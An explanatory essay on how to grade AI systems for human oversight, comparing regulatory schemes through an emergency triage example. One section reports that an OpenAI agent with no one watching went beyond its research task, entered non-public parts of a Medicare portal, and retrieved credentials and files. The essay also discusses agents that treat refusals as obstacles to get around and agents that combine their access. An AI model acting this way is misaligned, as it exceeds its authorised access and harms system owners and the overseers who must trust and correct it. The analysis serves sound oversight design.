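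Requiring people to approve every step doesn't guarantee that they pay attention either. Resilient Cyber reports that people approve 93% of permission requests. Like any agreement rate, this doesn't show how well they review, because the 7% they reject could include every dangerous request or none. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

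Blockchain News reports that Anthropic therefore opposes rules requiring approval for every action and wants better monitoring of agents in use instead. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people can run it with fewer interruptions, but its argument is still good for routine work. The argument is weaker for rare, irreversible actions, where a person who gets one request a week might give it proper attention. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, so their habits may be a poor guide to how people would supervise an agent that sends payments.

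### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September. Most of what is known comes from OpenAI, government statements and documents tabled in parliament.

*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, relays OpenAI's account of an experimental model given an ordinary research task. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI says it had not authorised. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system.

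Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on the tabled documents. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

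None of the published accounts mentions a person who approved the agent's steps or watched it work. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day.

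The direct harm seems to have been small. Acting Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said nobody's individual medical data had been accessed, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He was more concerned that the agent had gone beyond its task, saying "It wasn't asked to," according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

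Some of the facts are still in dispute. OpenAI said in a September email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Bot Mutiny reports that The Record, a cybersecurity news site, suggested some of the access may have been open to any visitor, though The Record's analysis came before OpenAI's fuller account. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs. Even a company with complete records of its agent's actions can evidently take months to work out what the agent did.

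### Which tier would it have been in?

Suppose someone had graded this agent on 17 June, knowing the task and the set-up but not the outcome.

| Test | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Domain list like the EU's | Not high-risk | Researching total spending on medicines isn't a listed use and decides nothing about anyone |
| Autonomy level | 5, the highest | No user seems to have had a part in the task after it began |
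| Access the agent was supposed to have | Low | It needed only to read public statistics |
| Access the agent could obtain | High | It could contact outside systems and lacked the usual safeguards |

The domain list does worst, because it grades the task, and the trouble came from how the agent carried it out. (The EU AI Act itself would probably not have applied to an internal test involving Australian websites.) The list might have put a similar agent in the high-risk tier if a company had sold it as suitable for almost anything, since its intended purposes could then include hiring or credit. But that tier's duties would still be designed for decisions about job applicants and borrowers.

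The autonomy level gives a better warning. The military's control categories would probably have given one too, because nobody was able to step in. Feng and colleagues' description of level 5 includes an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, which is roughly what happened here. But many of OpenAI's billions of other runs were presumably at level 5 too, and most were presumably harmless. Spending one minute on each of a billion runs would take about 17 million hours, or more than 8,000 people working full-time for a year, so a useful grade has to identify which runs need attention.

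Level 4 would have prevented the breach only if the agent had recognised that it was about to do something consequential and stopped to ask. An agent that treats a refusal as one more problem to solve may never send its approver a request.

Grading runs by the agent's access could have identified the ones that mattered, because an agent in a sealed test environment can't enter a government website. But the grader would have had to consider what the agent could reach if it ignored its instructions. A grade based only on the data the agent needed would have been low.

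Grading by the harm that occurred would also have been a mistake, because an agent with the same reach might have found a system full of patient records. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports further incidents that involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI classed two of these incidents as critical.

### Limit the reach or grade the autonomy?

One response is to focus less on an agent's autonomy and more on restricting what it can access. Access limits work when no supervisor is watching, and they don't depend on the agent recognising a dangerous action. Engineers can also test them before anyone uses the agent, whereas a supervisor's attention is hard to predict.

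Paubox's *OpenAI strengthens safety controls after model targeted Hugging Face* describes an August update from OpenAI, after one of its models targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI paused certain work with frontier models that could run code or access the internet. It then added sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, along with network isolation and continuous security testing.

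One objection to these limits is that agents need broad access to be useful. An agent with no internet access couldn't have looked up current spending on skin medicines. A list of approved websites would be less restrictive, but any sensible list for this task would have included the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI would also have had to restrict what the agent could do there, or give it a saved copy of the site. Such arrangements take work to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

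Limits can also fail when agents work together. Suppose one agent can read customer records but has no internet access, and another can use the internet but can't read the records. Each looks safe alone, but if they can exchange messages, the second can publish what the first has read. A grader would have to consider them together, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do for some linked agents.

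A limit also doesn't prevent mistakes within the permitted area, so the amount of supervision still matters there. Suppose a shop's agent handles 200 refund requests a day and wrongly pays four of them. If each refund is $50, the errors cost $200 a day. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each request and caught three of the four errors would save $150 a day, but the work would take almost seven hours and cost about $167 at $25 an hour, so the shop would do better to let the agent work alone. If each refund were $5,000, the same reviewer would save $15,000 a day. The agent's autonomy and error rate are the same in both cases, but the reviewer is justified only in the second.

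## One emergency triage tool under each scheme, and the arguments for severity, share or both

A hospital emergency department faces a harder version of the shop's choice about its refund agent, because a wrong decision can kill a patient. A triage nurse decides how urgently each new patient needs care. According to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, the nurse has 3 to 5 minutes to consider the patient's complaints, vital signs and medical history.

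Suppose a company sells a triage tool in three versions:

- The display version collects readings such as pulse and oxygen level from different machines, uses AI to match them to the right patient, and shows them to the nurse.
- The advice version also suggests an urgency score, which the nurse can accept or change.
- The automatic version puts patients in the queue by their scores, and nobody has to approve the order.

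Hospitals already use tools like the advice version. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* covers nine emergency departments in Shanghai where a system recommends one of four urgency levels to nurses. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool in three American departments.

In all three versions, the worst outcome is that someone having a heart attack waits too long. Severity is therefore constant, so any difference between the versions' grades should come from causal share.

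| Scheme | Display | Advice | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military index (1 is strictest) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| IMDRF category (IV is highest) | II | III | III |
| GDPR Article 22 | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply if the nurse really decides | Applies |
| EU AI Act | Exempt, unless it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment | High-risk | High-risk |
| Colorado's test | Not covered | Covered unless the hospital rebuts the presumption | Covered |

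The first and last rows are analogies. The military standard covers military equipment, and Colorado's law exempts most hospital decisions about patients, as well as medical devices that the FDA oversees.

### Why the schemes disagree about advice

The military matrix and Article 22 treat the advice version like the display, while the IMDRF and the AI Act treat it like the automatic version.

Under the military's control categories, the display and advice versions are both "influential", because each gives information to a nurse who then decides. A suggested score probably sways a nurse more than a row of readings does, but the categories don't distinguish between kinds of information. A strict grader could put both versions in category 2, which covers a display that an operator must act on immediately, and all three versions would then have an index of 1. Article 22 also groups the two versions,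 because a person makes the decision in both. If nurses nearly always adopted the score, the score itself might count as the decision under the SCHUFA judgment, though it isn't clear that the judgment applies to a score a hospital calculates for its own staff.

The IMDRF grades software by what its output is for. Sorting patients by urgency belongs under "drive clinical management", so the category is the same whether a nurse or the software does the final sorting. The software doesn't treat or diagnose anyone, which counts against category IV, although a grader could argue for that category because the hospital acts on the automatic queue immediately.

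The AI Act's high-risk list includes triage systems for emergency patients. The European Commission's draft guidelines are equally strict with a tool that listens to waiting emergency calls and alerts staff to the life-threatening ones, even though a person still decides which call comes first. The display version resembles a system the Commission would exempt, which shows first responders casualties' locations and body temperatures without ranking them. But if the display is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it is high-risk under the Act's product route, which has no exemption. Its tier could therefore depend on a question of device law that has little to do with how much the display influences the nurse.

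Another of the Commission's examples is harder to reconcile with these. The Commission would exempt a system that interprets wildfire or flood data to help decide where to place firefighters in advance, partly because human analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities. But a triage nurse also evaluates and confirms a score. Profiling may explain the difference, because the triage tool evaluates a person's health rather than a landscape.

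Colorado's test is the only one that could separate all three versions. The text passed by the Colorado General Assembly leaves out the display, which only presents information for human review. The suggested score triggers the presumption of material influence. If the hospital fails to rebut it, the advice and automatic versions carry the same duties. (In reality, a Colorado hospital would mostly just have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.)

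### How much does the advice change?

Nurses in the three American departments put 23.9% of patients in the two least urgent of five levels before they had the tool, and 35.4% afterwards. If nothing else had changed, the tool would have altered the level of at least 11 or 12 patients in 100.

Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before the tool was introduced with the 180 days after, without a control group, and the departments graded about 7,800 more patients in the later period. If all the extra patients had minor complaints, the low-urgency share would have risen to about 30% even if no nurse had graded differently. The extra patients would then leave about 5 patients in 100 unexplained. Some of the researchers also work for Danaher, a diagnostics company.

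An agreement rate would be even less informative. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that AI triage recommendations matched expert nurses' assessments in 76% to 92% of cases. As with VioGén's ratings, agreement doesn't show how many grades the tool changed. A hospital could find out by withholding the score for a random sample of patients, as Dane County's court did for defendants.

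### Expected harm and the number of decisions

None of the five schemes counts how many decisions a tool affects. A simple model of harm does:

expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × pass-through × severity

Suppose hospitals across the country use the advice version for a million patients a year, less than 1% of the more than 145 million annual emergency visits in the United States. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, it makes 20,000 errors, and if nurses fail to correct 7% of these, 1,400 patients get a wrong outcome. Suppose one hospital uses the automatic version for 10,000 patients over the same year. At the same error rate, it makes 200 errors, all of which become wrong outcomes. If the wrong outcomes are equally severe, the advice version does seven times as much harm in total.

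An individual patient is still much safer with the advice version, where the chance of a wrong outcome is 0.14% instead of 2%. Total and individual risk are relevant to different duties. Human review costs money for every patient, so it makes most sense where the risk per decision is high. Testing a model costs about the same however many patients it will handle. If $700,000 of extra work would halve either version's error rate, it would cost $1,000 per wrong outcome prevented in a year for the advice version and $7,000 for the automatic one. Scale is therefore a good reason to require more testing and monitoring of widely used tools, but not to give patients at small hospitals less protection.

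The 7% is an assumption, and it is probably too low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But those 560 include cases where the advice was right. If the advice was wrong in half of the 560, about 14% of the wrong outputs misled an expert.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) calls this kind of switch a "negative consultation" and counts it separately to isolate automation bias from other causes of error. Pass-through also includes errors the person had already made, as it did with CORA.

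The tissue experiment also exposes two simplifications in the model. First, the model leaves out corrections, but the advice led the experts to correct 29 wrong judgements as well as change 38 right ones to wrong. If the triage tool caused 1,400 wrong outcomes but prevented 3,000, patients would be better off with it. Second, the terms of the model may not be independent. Time pressure left the rate of changes from right to wrong at about 7%, but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A hospital that measured only pass-through during a busy night would miss that increase in the size of errors.

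### Severity alone, because reviewers are unreliable

A regulator can estimate severity before anyone uses a tool, and a company can't reduce it by adding a reviewer. The civil society groups that wanted to remove the AI Act's exemption for minor roles came close to supporting grading by severity alone, since the list of sensitive uses would then have set the tier almost by itself.

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against relying on reviewers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 policies and identifies two flaws. First, people generally can't perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies then create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for a bad algorithm onto the people overseeing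 it. Green later told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (reproduced in Hindi 2025, in *Green*), which is true of a triage nurse with 3 to 5 minutes per patient.

Causal share can also change after someone has measured it. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that average triage time at one Chinese emergency department fell by 23% with an AI system. The system may have saved the nurses typing, or they may have been checking less. The American hospitals had a financial reason not to worry about this. Their revenue rose by $15.4 million, or 11%, after they introduced the tool, mainly because they treated more patients.

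Ignoring causal share may also be a smaller mistake than ignoring severity, because severity varies more. An error is about 14 times as likely to cause a wrong outcome at 100% pass-through as at 7%. But in the military standard, the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss is 100 times the threshold for a marginal one, and a death is far more than 100 times as bad as a misplaced newsletter.

One reply to Green is that reviewers differ widely, as the radiologists and lung pathologists did. Triage nurses also have an advantage over officials who review files, because nurses see the patient. They can notice grey skin or laboured breathing, whatever the score is.

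Green's own proposal to shift from human to institutional oversight provides another reply. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. That evidence would have to include something like pass-through. Green's critique is therefore a strong argument against giving credit for merely having a reviewer, but a weak one when the reviewer has caught errors in a realistic test.

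Grading by severity alone also gives a hospital no regulatory reason to keep the nurse involved. At four minutes per patient, triage would have taken about 5,600 hours in the 180 days before the American departments got their tool. If the advice and automatic versions carry identical duties, the hospital may as well buy the one that saves more of those hours.

### Causal share alone, because duties should follow control

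If causal share sets the tier, the heaviest duties go to the people who can prevent the harm. With the display version, the nurse controls the order of the queue, so nurses need good training and enough time. With the automatic version, only the company and the hospital can prevent most mistakes, so making the nurse responsible would be unfair and useless. A hospital that paid for effective review would also benefit, because the review would lower the tool's tier.

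Few people want to grade oversight by share alone. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates come closest, since they grade how independently an agent operates and leave others to judge the harm. In Colorado, the industry group CCIA wanted a threshold closer to California's narrower one, but that threshold would still have applied within the Colorado law's list of sensitive fields.

Without a list of covered fields, a scheme based on share would overregulate trivial automation. Antivirus software blocks files and thermostats adjust the heating without human approval. Colorado's law has a list of fields and still excludes 14 kinds of technology by name, including antivirus software, firewalls and web caching. A scheme without the list would need many more exclusions, and most of them would in effect be judgments that severity is low.

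It would also assign tiers without regard to total harm. The single hospital's automatic queue would get the strictest tier and the nationwide advice tool would get a lighter one, although the advice tool causes 1,400 wrong outcomes and the queue causes 200.

### Combining the two

The US military, the IMDRF and the FDA all combine severity with some measure of the system's role in the decision. The combination comes closer to expected harm than either factor alone, but they still have to choose how much weight to give each.

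The IMDRF's grid in effect adds points for the software's role to points for the patient's condition. This is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities if each point represents the same multiple, as on a logarithmic scale. If that multiple is ten, moving from "treat or diagnose" to "drive" should mean pass-through falls from 100% to 10%. In the experiments with medical advice, wrong outputs caused between about 10 and 60 extra errors per 100, so a full step down would usually have lowered the grade too far. The military's matrix avoids this problem in the catastrophic column, where the index stays at 1 when an operator gains a veto.

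A combined scheme takes more work to administer because someone has to estimate and defend two quantities. Suppose a hospital measured pass-through by having nurses grade old cases during training. If one case in ten contained a planted error, 80 errors would require 800 cases, or about 53 hours of nurses' time at four minutes per case. A large hospital could spare those hours much more easily than a clinic with three nurses.

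Two tools with the same expected harm may also need different duties. If a regulator put a price on both harms, an advice tool that contributes to one death a year might do as much harm as an automatic system that loses thousands of parcels, but most people would still want someone to investigate the death.

### A minimum set by severity

One solution is to set minimum duties, such as testing, keeping logs and reporting incidents, for any tool used where a mistake could kill someone, however small the tool's causal share. Duties that take up staff time for every patient would still depend on causal share. The military and medical grids already work partly like this. In the military grid, software that can contribute to a catastrophic mishap has an index of 3 or stricter, and in the medical grid, software for a critical condition is never below category II.

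A floor would help most with the display version. If the screen freezes on the previous patient's pulse, the nurse may send someone in danger back to the waiting room. Under the AI Act, a company that used the exemption would have almost no duty to test for this.

The regulator would still have to decide which uses belong above the floor. A list of fields is too imprecise, because emergency departments also use software to order bandages. To avoid circularity, the minimum duties should also be ones that don't change the tool's causal share, such as testing.

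### A presumption that the hospital must rebut

A presumption of influence, like Colorado's, makes the hospital produce evidence of how the tool affects decisions.

Much depends on what evidence can rebut the presumption. A hospital might well rebut it by showing that the nurse took the patient's pulse herself, had enough time and was free to change the score. Those facts are good evidence of an independent review, but they could suffice even if the tool changed the urgency level of one patient in ten. A better rule would also require evidence of results, such as how nurses grade patients when the score is hidden or how many planted errors they catch.

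Companies therefore have a strong incentive to lengthen the list of acceptable rebuttals. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, asked Colorado to recognise documented and consistently applied rules as independent factors, including cut-offs based on bankruptcy or credit scores. It argued that software applying such a rule merely replicates a manual decision more efficiently. This is a fair point about a past bankruptcy, which a lender can check. But a credit score is usually the output of a computer model, and with a hard cut-off, that output alone decides the outcome for everyone below it. Treating the cut-off as an independent factor would exempt one of the clearest cases of material influence.

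A hospital could also run five small tests and submit only the one with the best results. Requiring it to register each test with the regulator before starting would make this harder.

### Regrading after measurement

The other option is to give a tool a provisional tier and revise that tier once people have used the tool for a while. Of the three designs, only this one responds directly to changing habits, but it needs a lot of data near the boundary between tiers.

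Suppose a tool moves to a lighter tier if its pass-through is below 20%. Nurses miss 12 of 80 planted errors, a pass-through of 15%. The true figure could plausibly be between about 7% and 23%, so the hospital hasn't shown that the tool qualifies. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 200 planted errors.

Regrading could also start a cycle. If nurses check carefully, pass-through is low and the tool moves to a lighter tier. The hospital might then cut the time allowed for triage, and pass-through would rise, but the tier wouldn't change until the next measurement. A regulator could allow the lighter tier only if the hospital keeps the same time per patient as during the test. It could also move a tool to a stricter tier after one bad result, but to a lighter one only after two good results a year apart. Some hospitals would then do more review than necessary for a year,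 but that is better than learning from patient deaths that they did too little.

A major update to the model should make the tier provisional again. Nurses who have learned that the old model underrates chest pain in young women may not notice that the new one underrates infections in the elderly.
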